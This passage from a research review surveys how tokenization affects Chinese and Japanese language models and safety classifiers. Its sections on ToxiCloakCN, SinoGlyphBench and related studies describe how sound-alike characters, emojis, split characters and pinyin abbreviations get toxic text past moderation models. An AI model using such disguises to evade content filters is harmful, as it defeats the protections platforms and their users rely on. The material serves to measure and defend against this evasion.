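2. Divide each training text in up to 100 different ways and give all the versions to the classifier.
3. Keep the version for which the classifier came closest to the correct label.
4. Train a new tokenizer to divide texts in the way that worked best.

They also used the correct labels of the test texts to pick the best of 100 divisions for each, which nobody could do in practice but which gives an upper limit. With a unigram tokenizer, the F1 scores were:

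| Task | Original cuts | Tuned cuts | Best of 100 cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, sentiment on Weibo | 93.00 | 93.13 | 97.76 |
| Chinese, product category | 48.15 | 48.24 | 71.94 |
| Chinese, product rating | 47.92 | 48.75 | 79.85 |
| Japanese, sentiment on Twitter | 86.28 | 86.36 | 94.57 |
| Japanese, sentiment on Twitter (WRIME) | 44.83 | 45.41 | 75.05 |
| English, sentiment on Twitter | 77.50 | 77.64 | 90.57 |

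Tuning helped every time, but by less than 1 point. With two other tokenizers, the largest gain was 1.33 points, and the scores for product category fell slightly. An earlier method from Hiraoka's group, which adjusts a unigram tokenizer together with the classifier, gained at most 0.17 points on the same tasks in Chinese and Japanese, and 0.27 in English.

Hiraoka and Iwakura see the much higher scores in the last column as room for improvement. Better boundaries don't account for the whole gap, because a classifier that gets 100 attempts at a text will sometimes hit the right label by luck. If it guessed at random among five ratings, at least one of the 100 guesses would almost certainly be right. The gap does show that the classifier often changed its answer when only the boundaries changed. This weakness also matters for refusal training, as discussed later. English had a large gap too,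 so the weakness isn't confined to scripts without spaces.

### Sentences built to mislead a tokenizer

The older experiments measured averages over ordinary text, in which harmful cuts might be too rare to affect the score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Matters! Degrading Large Language Models through Challenging Their Tokenization*, looked for the worst cases. They wrote sentences in which the end of one word and the beginning of the next form a third word, which they call a trap word. In English they had to leave out a space. People read "movestable" as "moves table", but a tokenizer may cut it into "move" and "stable". Chinese is written without spaces, so they could use normally written sentences, such as the Chinese for "the US will disagree", which contains the trap word 國會 ("Congress").

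Wang and colleagues wrote some sentences by hand and had GPT-4 write others. A program found 1,764,692 pairs of words that contained a trap, using the 24,953 Chinese tokens in the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen-7B. They picked 8,000 pairs at random and asked GPT-4 for a sentence and a question about each. They kept a sentence only if the trap word was a token both in the sentence and in the model's answer to the question. After three rounds, 894 sentences remained, and a manual check reduced these to 231.

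Wang and colleagues report that leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-max, gave wrong or nonsensical answers to such questions. Because they selected sentences on which a model had already failed, the results don't show how often ordinary Chinese text causes the same problem. It seems uncommon, since even among pairs chosen to contain a trap, only about 11% led to a sentence that passed the filter.

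The tokenizer may not cause every failure. A sentence with a trap word is ambiguous, and a model might prefer the more common reading however the tokenizer cuts it. Sproat and colleagues' statistical segmenter made this kind of mistake in the 1990s when it found "road" in the sentence about the sick horse. Giving the same sentences to models whose tokenizers cut them correctly would separate the two explanations. If those models also fail, the ambiguity is the cause.

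Another paper from the same year, *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024), reports that models from the Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-4 families struggled with typographical variations across thirteen tasks. These models differed in far more than their tokenizers, so neither paper could isolate how much the tokenizer contributed to the errors. Much more capable models have since replaced the ones tested in both papers.

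### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers

Altıntaş and colleagues addressed the problem by training 14 models with the same design, starting values and mixture of text. Each model had about one billion parameters, not counting those that depend on vocabulary size. The tokenizers came from existing models, including GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen-3. Every model trained on about 100 billion tokens, 15 billion of them Chinese.

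In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) later tested the same 14 models on standard benchmarks. The next table combines the token counts from Altıntaş and colleagues with scores from both papers. Simple questions are items such as "The capital of France is", with four possible answers. CLUE is a set of Chinese language understanding tests, and ZhoBLiMP tests whether a model can tell which of two Chinese sentences is grammatical.

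| Tokenizer | Tokens per Chinese word | Simple questions | CLUE | ZhoBLiMP | Average of 13 Chinese benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | 5.00 | 88 | 43.6 | 86.0 | 42.5 |
| TokenMonster | 4.92 | 85 | 43.5 | 89.1 | 42.8 |
| GPT-2 | 3.54 | 93 | 43.4 | 87.8 | 42.8 |
| mBERT | 1.68 | 88 | 34.5 | 87.2 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.49 | 97 | 43.5 | 87.9 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.44 | 90 | 43.5 | 87.2 | 43.3 |
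| Qwen-3 | 1.21 | 97 | 43.5 | 87.2 | 43.0 |

TokenMonster's developer built its vocabulary from English text alone, so it splits Chinese almost byte by byte. The model trained with it nevertheless had the highest ZhoBLiMP score of the 14 models. GPT-2's tokenizer uses nearly three times as many tokens per Chinese word as Qwen-3's, yet the models trained with them differ by only 0.1 points on CLUE and 0.2 points on average. The models with more tokens per word also trained on less text, because all 14 trained on the same number of tokens. That number covered about 100 gigabytes of text with ByT5's tokenizer, compared with 411 with Qwen-3's.

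This is fairly good evidence that a model can learn to read Chinese even when the tokenizer splits most characters. But many of the benchmarks were so hard for models of this size that small differences would not show up. Guessing would score 38.9 on CLUE, and most of the models scored only about 5 points higher. mBERT's low score probably has little to do with Chinese, because it also had the lowest average in English. Chinese also made up 15% of the training tokens, and a commercial model trained on a smaller share might learn to assemble characters from bytes less well.

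### Altered Chinese text

Altıntaş and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens when users type in unexpected ways. Native speakers altered the simple questions in various ways, and the researchers measured the relative drop in accuracy:

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

If a model falls from 90% to 72%, the relative drop is 20%. A negative drop means that accuracy rose. Across the 14 models, the Chinese results were:

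| Change to the Chinese questions | Average drop | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters added | −1% | −14% (Aya) | 13% (GPT-2) |
| Traditional instead of simplified characters | 11% | 2% (TokenMonster) | 18% (four models) |
| Keyboard errors | 19% | 11% (three models) | 27% (GPT-2) |
| Scanning errors | 24% | 10% (Comma) | 40% (GPT-4o) |
| Pinyin without tone marks | 60% | 46% (ByT5) | 67% (GPT-2, GPT-4o) |

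Inserting invisible characters comes closest to testing the effect of boundaries alone. If a tokenizer keeps these zero-width Unicode characters, adding one in the middle of a familiar token forces a new cut there, although the text looks the same. On average, this made no difference in Chinese. Two of the tokenizers remove or normalize the characters, so the insertions don't test them, but with most of the others, performance also fell only slightly or improved.

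Pinyin, which spells Chinese in Latin letters, had by far the largest effect. It cut average accuracy by 60%, from 92% to about 37%, while guessing would give 25%. Altıntaş and colleagues had put spaces between the syllables, which should have made the boundaries easier to find. When they left the spaces out, the average drop was 53%, so the extra boundaries didn't help. Pinyin is rare in training text, and without tone marks many different words look identical. ByT5, which reads single bytes and has no tokens to break, still lost 46%. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the unfamiliar and ambiguous spelling.

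A misspelling can change a token without breaking it up. When "week" became "weak" in one English question, 6 of the 14 models then failed, although each word has its own token. A filter trained on correctly spelled threats could fail in the same way when a misspelling produces another common word.

TokenMonster had the smallest average drop across all languages and changes (17%), while most models lost 22% to 27%. However, a model with a smaller relative drop can still score lower. With traditional characters, TokenMonster fell from 85% to about 83%, while Llama 3.2 lost 9% of a higher original score and still ended at about 88%. An operator choosing a tokenizer for a Chinese classifier would have to decide whether smaller drops justify lower accuracy on ordinary text.

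Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design is the dominant influence on robustness. They cite average drops of 26%, 26% and 22% for models with Llama 3.2's tokenizer at 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters, and only modestly greater robustness in much larger commercial models. These results show that size alone doesn't solve the problem. But for several of the Chinese changes, the kind of change mattered more than the choice of tokenizer. The samples were also small, with 485 Chinese examples covering 18 kinds of change. That is about 27 examples per kind, so one answer can move a model's score for that kind by almost 4 points.

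### Looking for a measure of good tokens

Since the 14 models differed somewhat, Lopardo and colleagues asked whether any property of a tokenizer could predict which model would do better. They tested 29 measures, including vocabulary size and tokens per byte, on 159 models in nine languages. They also trained new Thai models with vocabularies ranging from 8,192 to 114,688 entries. No measure predicted performance reliably across languages, tasks and groups of models. The strongest overall correlation was 0.27, and adding any measure to a prediction based on model size explained at most another 1.5% of the variation in scores.

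One of their measures bears directly on badly placed boundaries. It uses the statistics that Hu and colleagues developed for marking likely word boundaries in Chinese:

U = lowest association between neighboring characters in the token + 4 × lower of the token's two edge entropies

The association between two characters compares how often they occur together with how often chance would bring them together:

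association = log(pair count × total number of pairs / (count of first character × count of second character))

Suppose a text has 10,000 pairs, in which 國 occurs 20 times, 會 occurs 40 times and 國會 occurs 8 times. The association is log(8 × 10,000 / 800) = log 100, or about 4.6. Edge entropy is high when many different characters can come before or after the token, as usually happens at the edge of a word. A high U therefore means that a token's characters occur together more often than chance would predict, and that the token begins and ends where a word is likely to.

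If such tokens help a model, tokenizers with a higher average U should produce better models. In English, a higher U went with worse performance among the TokSuite models, with a correlation of −0.85. In Chinese, U had no correlation with performance. The Chinese result is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all Chinese character pairs in the vocabularies were strongly associated, so U barely differed between tokenizers.

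Lopardo and colleagues expect that anyone who tests one measure on a few tasks or a single model family will often find a significant correlation that doesn't hold elsewhere. This is a reason for caution about the link Chiu found in TokLens between keeping words whole and benchmark scores.

### Spam phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary

Research on split words and characters deals with tokens that are too short. Overlong tokens have had less attention, and the clearest Chinese examples come from spam. GPT-4o's vocabulary contains about 1,660 tokens of more than two Chinese characters. Zhang and colleagues had a panel of six experts classify them, and 773 (46.6%) were what they call polluted tokens:

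| Category | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | 459 | 天天中彩票 ("win the lottery every day") |
| Adult content | 219 | 青青草 ("green grass", the name of a pornographic app) |
| Online video | 47 | 免费视频 ("free video") |
| Other odd phrases | 34 | 给主人留下些什么吧 ("leave something for the owner") |
| Unofficial online games | 14 | 传奇私服 ("Legend private server") |

Byte-pair encoding creates such tokens when a phrase occurs very often in the tokenizer's training text. Spam repeats the same phrases many times, sometimes on legitimate websites. Zhang and colleagues found a Chinese news page with spam at the top and bottom in mC4, a public collection of web text. One gambling phrase, 大发快三, occurred 67 times. Because Chinese has no spaces to stop the merging, even a nine-character sentence can become one token.

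The tokenizer merges frequent phrases early and gives them low token numbers. From these numbers, Zhang and colleagues estimate that pages related to one pornographic actress made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training text. OpenAI hasn't published the training data, so nobody outside the company can check the estimate.

Other vocabularies have far fewer of these tokens. A detector that Zhang and colleagues trained on the experts' labels found 48 in the vocabulary of Qwen 2 to 3 (1.00% of its long Chinese tokens) and 17 in DeepSeek-V3's (0.17%). The experts found none in the older GPT-4's vocabulary. GPT-5 and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models kept GPT-4o's vocabulary.

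Zhang and colleagues asked several OpenAI models to explain or repeat ordinary Chinese tokens and polluted ones. The percentages of correct answers include:

| Model | Explained, ordinary | Explained, polluted | Repeated, ordinary | Repeated, polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |
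| o4-mini | 91.4 | 39.7 | 92.6 | 36.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo is a useful comparison because its older vocabulary divides the same phrases into smaller tokens. It also did 13.9 points worse at explaining them than at explaining ordinary phrases, so some of the difficulty lies in the phrases themselves. GPT-4o did 44.3 points worse. It also failed to repeat almost half of the phrases, a task that doesn't require knowing what they mean. The two models differ in other ways, but their different vocabularies are the most likely explanation for most of the gap.

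When GPT-4o failed, it often produced other spam phrases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these tokens appeared next to each other on spam pages in the first stage of training but hardly ever in the later stages, where models learn to follow instructions. GPT-4o would then have learned which phrases occur together without learning to use them.

Ads for gambling and pornography are among the content Chinese platforms most want to catch, and a classifier with this vocabulary receives some of the most common phrases in these ads as tokens that the underlying model handles badly. But a classifier doesn't need to explain or repeat a phrase, so if its training examples include 天天中彩票 labeled as gambling, the single token could be an unusually clear signal. Without such examples, the classifier might miss the phrase. Zhang and colleagues didn't test classification, so these tokens could either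 help or hurt it.

### Two ways of studying boundaries

Results from research on word segmentation and on tokenizers are hard to combine because the two have had different aims. The SIGHAN contests measured, to a tenth of a point, how closely programs matched word boundaries marked by people, but didn't test whether closer matches improved any program that used the segmented text. Tokenizer researchers have no correct division to compare with, so they count tokens or train a model and measure its performance.

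| | Word segmentation | Tokenizers |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Word or morpheme | Entry in a fixed vocabulary |
| Standard of correctness | Text that people divided according to written guidelines | None for a single text; token counts and model performance serve instead |
| Typical error | Splitting a new name or joining it to its neighbors | Splitting a rare character into bytes, or merging a frequent phrase into one token |
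| Measured effect on labeling whole texts | Chinese: words scored between 1.09 points below and 0.05 above characters. Japanese reviews: an analyzer changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, except with WordPiece | Chinese and Japanese: tuning the cuts added at most 1.33 points |
| Measured effect on other tasks | Finding Japanese names: up to 22 points better with an analyzer, again leaving out WordPiece | Chinese language understanding: 13 of 14 tokenizers within 2.2 points. Explaining spam phrases: GPT-4o 44 points worse than on ordinary tokens |

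## Mixed scripts and variant spellings

Classifiers performed fairly well when researchers moved the token boundaries without changing the text. But writers can also change the characters. Japanese readers recognize a word in any of three scripts, and Chinese readers can often work out the intended word from characters that sound like it. A classifier then has to match different tokens to the same word.

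### One word in many forms

Japanese writers choose between kanji and hiragana, and they often switch to katakana for emphasis, much as an English writer might use italics. *Lenient Evaluation of Japanese Speech Recognition* (2023) gives the example of *dame* ("not allowed"), which is common in both hiragana (だめ) and katakana (ダメ) and occasionally appears in kanji (駄目).

Writers in mainland China use simplified Chinese characters, while those in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau mainly use traditional ones. Chinese also has many words that sound alike, and they are easy to confuse when typing because most people type a word in pinyin and pick the characters from a list. *Sub-Character Tokenization for Chinese Pretrained Language Models* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that typing *yiyi* brings up 意义 ("meaning"), 异议 ("objection") and more than a dozen other words.

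The word 意義 ("meaning" or "significance") exists in both languages, so it can illustrate most of these forms. ByT5's tokens are simply the bytes of the text:

| Form | Text | ByT5 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese kanji, also traditional Chinese | 意義 | E6 84 8F E7 BE A9 |
| Hiragana | いぎ | E3 81 84 E3 81 8E |
| Katakana | イギ | E3 82 A4 E3 82 AE |
| Japanese in Latin letters | igi | 69 67 69 |
| Simplified Chinese | 意义 | E6 84 8F E4 B9 89 |
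| Pinyin without tone marks | yiyi | 79 69 79 69 |
| Chinese sound-alike ("objection") | 异议 | E5 BC 82 E8 AE AE |

The simplified form 意义 and the traditional form 意義 share their first three tokens because both begin with the character 意. The hiragana and katakana forms share only E3, the byte that begins every kana character. The sound-alike 异议 shares no token with 意义. The result is similar with mBERT, which gives each Chinese character its own token. 意义 and 意義 share one of their two tokens, and 异议 shares none with either.

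A model can still learn that two spellings mean the same thing if it sees both in similar sentences. Training text contains plenty of both simplified and traditional Chinese, so 意义 and 意義 should be easy to connect. Learning that 异议 might stand for 意义 is much harder, because 异议 nearly always means "objection".

### Benchmarks of disguised Chinese

Some people use unusual spellings to get insults past a filter. To test how well models detect them, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ToxiCloakCN*, took 4,582 sentences from an existing collection of Chinese posts, half of them offensive. They made one version with sound-alike characters and another with emojis, changing about 30% of the characters. Their measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for offensive and harmless text. With instructions in Chinese, the results were:

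| Model | Original | Sound-alikes | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.6 | 72.7 | 75.4 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 70.0 | 66.9 | 64.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.1 | 66.9 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.9 | 66.6 | 64.9 |
| COLDetector (based on BERT) | 62.5 | 58.2 | 61.5 |

GPT-4o's performance dropped the most on sound-alikes, but it remained the best model. The other models had lower scores to begin with, partly because Xiao and colleagues had favored harmless sentences that contained swear words, which made even the original sentences difficult.

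Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, built a larger set of 20,087 toxic texts with eight kinds of changes. Native speakers rated how readable the altered texts were, from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded any that scored below 3. Averaged over nine models with Chinese instructions, the detection rates were:

| Change | Readability | Toxic texts detected |
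|---|---|---|
| None | not rated | 86.2% |
| Traditional characters | 4.5 | 89.7% |
| Full pinyin | 4.4 | 79.4% |
| Characters in a different order | 3.8 | 77.5% |
| Emojis | 3.9 | 73.6% |
| Characters split into parts | 3.5 | 69.4% |
| Look-alike characters | 3.7 | 69.3% |
| First letters of the pinyin | 3.5 | 56.5% |
| Sound-alike characters | 4.2 | 51.3% |

People found sound-alikes almost as easy to read as traditional characters, but the models detected texts with sound-alikes 38 percentage points less often than texts with traditional characters. GPT-4o caught 49.0% of the texts with sound-alikes with Chinese instructions but only 20.9% with English ones, although the texts and their tokens were the same. All the altered texts were toxic, so these rates don't show how often unusual spelling makes a model flag a harmless message.

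Real users vary spellings more inventively than a program that swaps characters. *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) collected 500 posts from the Chinese social network RedNote in which users had replaced characters by sound. Half were offensive, and the rest were mostly wordplay or typing errors. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, had a precision of 87.7% but a recall of only 54.4%, for an F1 of 67.2. Qwen2.5-72B scored 89.1 on posts that used Latin letters and 57.4 on those that used other Chinese characters. The posts have no versions in ordinary spelling to compare with, so the benchmark can't measure how much of the difficulty came from the spelling.

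Newer models also make mistakes on altered characters. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of them, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It used 980 texts and either split characters into their parts or replaced the parts with similar-looking symbols from other scripts. Two people shown the altered characters without context identified the originals 99% of the time. The models had to choose among four labels for each text, and their accuracy fell by 5.0 percentage points when the characters were altered. They missed 6.1 points more of the harmful texts and wrongly flagged 4.7 points more of the others.

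More decisions changed than these averages show. The models kept only 75.7% of the decisions they had gotten right on the original texts. If 650 of 1,000 decisions were right at first, about 158 of those would become wrong, and about 108 wrong decisions would have to become right for accuracy to fall by only 5 points. Many of the texts were hard to label even for people. Before discussing their differences, the annotators had an agreement of only 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

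### Changed tokens or a missed pun

A model may miss a disguised insult because it doesn't link the new tokens to the intended word, or because it lacks background knowledge that readers share. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), which studies coded language in online reviews, takes its title from a harmless example. *Bào*, the first syllable of the Chinese for "newspaper", sounds like *bù hǎo* ("not good") said quickly. Even with an ideal tokenizer, a model could miss the meaning if it hasn't learned this wordplay.

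Comparing different kinds of changes helps separate the two causes. Results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B are available for three of them:

| What changed | Does the reader need a pun? | Effect on Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cuts: the same text as single characters | no | 3.6 points lower on knowledge questions, 2.0 on math |
| Some characters: traditional instead of simplified | no | 6.2 points lower on toxic text |
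| Some characters: sound-alikes | yes | 37.4 points lower on toxic text |

The first row comes from *Broken Tokens?* (2025), and the others from Yang and colleagues. The 6.2-point drop was the largest that traditional characters caused in any of the nine models, whichever language the instructions were in. New tokens therefore reduce performance only slightly if the model has learned what they mean. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differ and models have seen far more traditional Chinese than disguised insults.

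The sound-alike result can still depend indirectly on tokenization. A token for 异 contains no information about how the character sounds, so the model has to learn pronunciations from dictionaries, poems, jokes and other text. Researchers have tried to supply this information by adding pinyin next to the original text, which leaves the original tokens in place.

Guo and colleagues found that adding pinyin reduced the number of offensive posts GPT-4o missed from 141 to 125 out of 250, and the number Qwen2.5-32B missed from 119 to 105. Most of the missed posts were still missed. Without ordinary versions of the posts for comparison, they can't tell how much accuracy was lost, which weakens their claim that pinyin recovers much of it. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4o missed 157 posts. In one case it interpreted a disguised insult as "This building is sheltered from the wind" and explained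 why that was harmless.

Xiao and colleagues concluded earlier that adding pinyin made all their models worse. This was true of the three smaller language models, which lost 1.8 to 2.8 points on sound-alikes with Chinese instructions. But GPT-4o gained 1.4 points on the same test, though it lost 3.3 on ordinary text. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and a model probably needs to know pinyin well to benefit from it.

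Showing the text as a picture bypasses the text tokenizer. When Wang and colleagues did this, models kept 80.7% of their correct decisions on characters with symbols from other scripts, compared with 76.2% for text. But on characters split into parts, they kept only 78.1%, compared with 83.6% for text. Two of the 12 models couldn't read images, so the picture and text results come from slightly different groups of models. Using pictures seems to replace some tokenization problems with visual recognition problems.

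Wang and colleagues also had each model copy the text it saw, write out the intended message and then choose a label, which showed where the first error occurred. Depending on how strictly they compared the answers, 17% to 34% of responses went wrong at copying, 10% to 15% at recovering the message, and 27% to 39% only at the label. The models chose the right label for only about 65% of the original texts, so many of the labeling errors were probably unrelated to spelling.

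A clearer experiment would test each model on ordinary and disguised versions of a text, each with and without a note explaining the pun. If the note raised the disguised version's score to match the ordinary one's, the model had lacked knowledge of the pun. If a gap remained, repeating the test on models that differ only in their tokenizers would show whether tokenization caused it.

### Japanese spellings and English words

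There appears to be no Japanese equivalent of these benchmarks. The closest test uses quiz questions. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, gave 384 multiple-choice questions to 11 models, changing about 10% of the words or characters that each kind of error could affect:

| Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
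| Wide versions of Latin letters and digits | 61.0% |
| English words typed in Japanese mode, giving a mixture of scripts | 60.9% |
| Sound-alike words | 60.5% |
| Two keystrokes in the wrong order | 56.2% |
| One wrong key | 54.2% |

Keyboard errors affected the models' answers most because Japanese input software converts keystrokes into kanji and kana, so one wrong key can turn a word into nonsense. Replacing words with sound-alikes made almost no difference. In a question about a game console "as of 2024", the researchers replaced 現在 ("now") with 原罪 ("original sin"), which is also pronounced *genzai*, and the models could still answer from the other words.

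A moderator can't count on such help, because one altered word may be the only offensive part of a message. In SinoGlyphBench, altering only the words that determined the label lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, compared with 2.1 points for altering only the words around them. The Japanese test was also mild, so it provides little evidence about deliberate disguises in Japanese. It used sound-alikes from short lists prepared in advance, and many everyday questions contain few or no Latin letters to convert.

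Chinese and Japanese writers also use English words in ordinary sentences, where Latin letters can be ambiguous. For example, the pinyin for 我们 ("we") is *women*, so a classifier needs context to distinguish it from the English word. None of these benchmarks reports separate scores for sentences that include English words, so the effect of such sentences on moderation is unclear.

### Restoring the usual spelling

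The remedy that takes the least computing time is Unicode normalization, which replaces different codes for essentially the same character with one standard code. A common form, NFKC, turns the wide letters ＡＩ into AI and narrow katakana into normal-width katakana, but it can also remove meaningful differences, for example by changing 5² to 52. Normalization helps keyword filters, which need an exact match. Language models may gain little, since wide letters didn't lower their scores in Mibayashi and Ohshima's test.

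NFKC doesn't convert traditional characters to simplified ones, kanji to kana, or sound-alikes to the intended word. Converting traditional characters to simplified ones requires a separate table and loses some distinctions. For example, simplified 发 stands for both 發 ("send out") and 髮 ("hair").

Converting all Japanese text to kana brings back the problem of word segmentation, because the pronunciation of kanji depends on the word they belong to. *Language Complexity and Speech Recognition Accuracy* (2024) therefore used a morphological analyzer before converting its text. Correct word boundaries don't always determine the pronunciation, since 人気 can be read as *ninki* ("popularity") or *hitoke* ("signs of people").

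Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cloak!*, developed a method for restoring sound-alikes in Chinese:

1. Link all characters that have the same pinyin without tones, or that speakers of some dialects confuse.
2. Find every string in the text that could sound like a word on a list of toxic words.
3. Use a language model to compare the probability of the sentence before and after putting the toxic word in.
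4. Make the replacement that raises the probability most, then repeat until none raises it.

The probabilities are essential because sound alone causes many false matches. For example, 干净 ("clean") sounds similar to a slang word for someone who argues for the sake of it. On the sound-alike sentences from ToxiCloakCN, the results for individual characters were:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
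| Sound matching only | 9.7% | 77.8% |
| Sound matching and a language model | 90.4% | 64.1% |

Without the language model, more than nine out of ten replacements would have put a toxic word where it didn't belong. When the method used the model, it missed about a third of the disguised characters. It can't restore words that aren't on the list, so someone has to collect new slang, as with an ordinary keyword filter.

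### Tokenizers that encode sound or shape

Si and colleagues built pronunciation into the tokenizer. Their program converts each character to a pinyin syllable with its tone, then applies the unigram method to the result. One version leaves out the numbers that distinguish characters with the same pronunciation, so 意义 and 异议 produce the same tokens.

They trained small BERT-style models with different tokenizers on the same 2.3 gigabytes of Chinese text. They then trained the models for each task on ordinary text, and replaced up to 37.5% of the characters in the test texts with random sound-alikes. Accuracy at the highest level was:

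| Task | Single characters, original | Single characters, altered | Subwords, original | Subwords, altered | Pinyin, original and altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 64.10 | 25.20 | 64.09 | 25.72 | 63.28 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 68.37 | 36.36 | 68.84 | 38.28 | 67.91 |
| Reading comprehension | 53.13 | 43.95 | 53.55 | 43.58 | 53.65 |

This is the clearest evidence that a tokenizer can protect a classifier against sound-alikes, because the models differed only in their tokenizers. The pinyin model's score didn't drop because sound-alikes left its input unchanged. On ordinary text, it scored 0.8 points below the better of the other two models on news topics, 0.9 points below on the sentence task, and slightly above both on reading comprehension. It also used fewer tokens, averaging 175 for long app descriptions, compared with 289 for the single-character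 tokenizer.

The protection covers only exact sound-alikes. Replacing a character with one that has a different tone still changes the tokens, and Guo and colleagues describe such near matches as far more common in real posts than exact ones. Si and colleagues also tested a pinyin version that keeps sound-alikes distinct, using questions that people with various accents had dictated to speech recognition software. On pairs of questions with the same meaning, its accuracy fell from 73.2% to 45.2%, almost as much as the single-character model's (73.0% to 44.1%).

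Using such a tokenizer requires training a new model, and a chatbot would need another way to choose between sound-alikes when it writes. Si and colleagues also encoded characters by their shape, and the resulting models did about as well as the others on ordinary text. Their tests with altered text covered typing and speech errors, so they don't show whether encoding by shape helps with look-alike characters.

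Models that read characters or bytes don't solve the problem by themselves. The single-character models in the table lost about as much as the subword models. Bytes don't indicate how a character sounds either. For example, 意 and 异 are both pronounced yì but have different bytes. As described earlier, ByT5 lost almost half its accuracy when pinyin replaced Chinese characters. Its token sequences are also long.

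### Training on variants

Developers can keep the tokenizer and show the model examples of altered text. Yang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini, either by putting ten examples of each kind of change in the instructions or by training it further on ten examples in total:

| Method | Split characters detected | First letters detected | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 59.0% | 50.5% | 2.7% |
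| Examples in the instructions | 87.1% | 92.5% | 4.0% |
| Further training | 98.1% | 98.6% | 30.6% |

Further training made the model flag far too many harmless messages. If 50 of 1,000 messages were toxic and contained split characters, the model without examples would catch about 30 of them and wrongly flag 26 harmless messages. After further training, it would catch 49 and wrongly flag 291. Including examples in the instructions caused far fewer false alarms than further training, but it makes every request longer. With either method, native speakers found that the model often flagged a text without correctly interpreting the disguise.

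A larger training set may avoid this. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation*, added 7,000 sentences with sound-alikes, about half of them harmless, to 25,726 ordinary ones. A BERT model's F1 rose from 77.1 to 80.4 on altered text and from 78.5 to 79.3 on ordinary text. Qwen2.5-7B gained 22.3 points on altered text and 16.9 on ordinary text. Since Qwen improved almost as much on ordinary text, most of its gain can't come from learning sound-alikes.

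Some of Wu and colleagues' comparisons also seem to exaggerate the benefit. They report a rise in Mistral's score on the sound-alike sentences in ToxiCloakCN from 54.7 to 71.8. But Xiao and colleagues had measured 66.9 for Mistral after training on the same ordinary dataset, and starting from that score would reduce the gain from 17.1 points to 4.9. Another of Wu and colleagues' starting scores, for Qwen2.5-3B, is impossible. They give a recall of 96.6% and a precision of 45.3% on 3,000 sentences, 1,526 of them offensive, but the model would have had to flag 3,254 sentences to get those results.

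A moderation model's training data can't include slang that users invent later. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) describes a model that uses a search tool to look up unfamiliar words before classifying a text. This supplies missing knowledge without changing the tokenizer, but each search adds delay, and very new terms may not be explained online. The model's instructions also class political allusions as unsafe, so the searches can help it censor political jokes as well as recognize disguised insults.

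## Safety classifiers tested in Chinese and Japanese

Many safety classifiers do worse on Chinese and Japanese than on English, even when the text uses ordinary spelling, as most messages that a moderator reads do. Tokenization and the shortage of safety data could both cause this. Several recent tests vary one while holding the other roughly constant, and their results suggest that the shortage of data is the main cause.

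### An English test translated into Japanese

WildGuardTest is an English test with 1,725 prompts, each paired with a chatbot's response. Its labels record whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether it is a refusal. Some prompts are adversarial, meaning they disguise a harmful request, for example as fiction. In *WildGuardTestJP*, Kavumba, Bertolissi and colleagues (2026) translated the test into Japanese at SB Intuitions, which develops the Japanese language model Sarashina.

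Chatbots often refuse to translate harmful text because they mistake the task for a request to produce it. The researchers therefore started with Seed-X-PPO-7B, a translation model that didn't refuse:

1. Seed-X translated each text, criticized its own translation and revised it.
2. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rated each translation as bad, partially correct or entirely correct. It rated 71 prompts and 111 responses as bad.
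3. Up to three other models tried those texts again, and the researchers used a new version if it got the top rating.
4. In 11 cases all three failed, and the researchers kept Seed-X's version.

Seven people then labeled 200 of the translated samples. Their labels matched the English ones for 79.5% of the prompts, 87.5% of the responses and 88.0% of the refusals. Agreement on prompts, adjusted for chance, was 0.60, compared with 0.50 for the original English test, so the translation doesn't seem to have made the meaning less clear. But because the labelers disagreed with the English label for about one prompt in five, a difference of a point or two between classifiers may only reflect disputed labels.

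The next table gives F1 scores on prompts. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report the English and Chinese scores in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. They used their own machine translation for the Chinese version.

| Classifier | English | Chinese | Japanese | Change from English to Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 54.2 | 49.2 | 46.2 | −8.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 76.4 | 70.3 | 67.1 | −9.3 |
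| WildGuard | 88.9 | 82.0 | 77.3 | −11.6 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 88.1 | 87.2 | 88.5 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict (Alibaba) | 88.9 | 88.0 | 87.9 | −1.0 |

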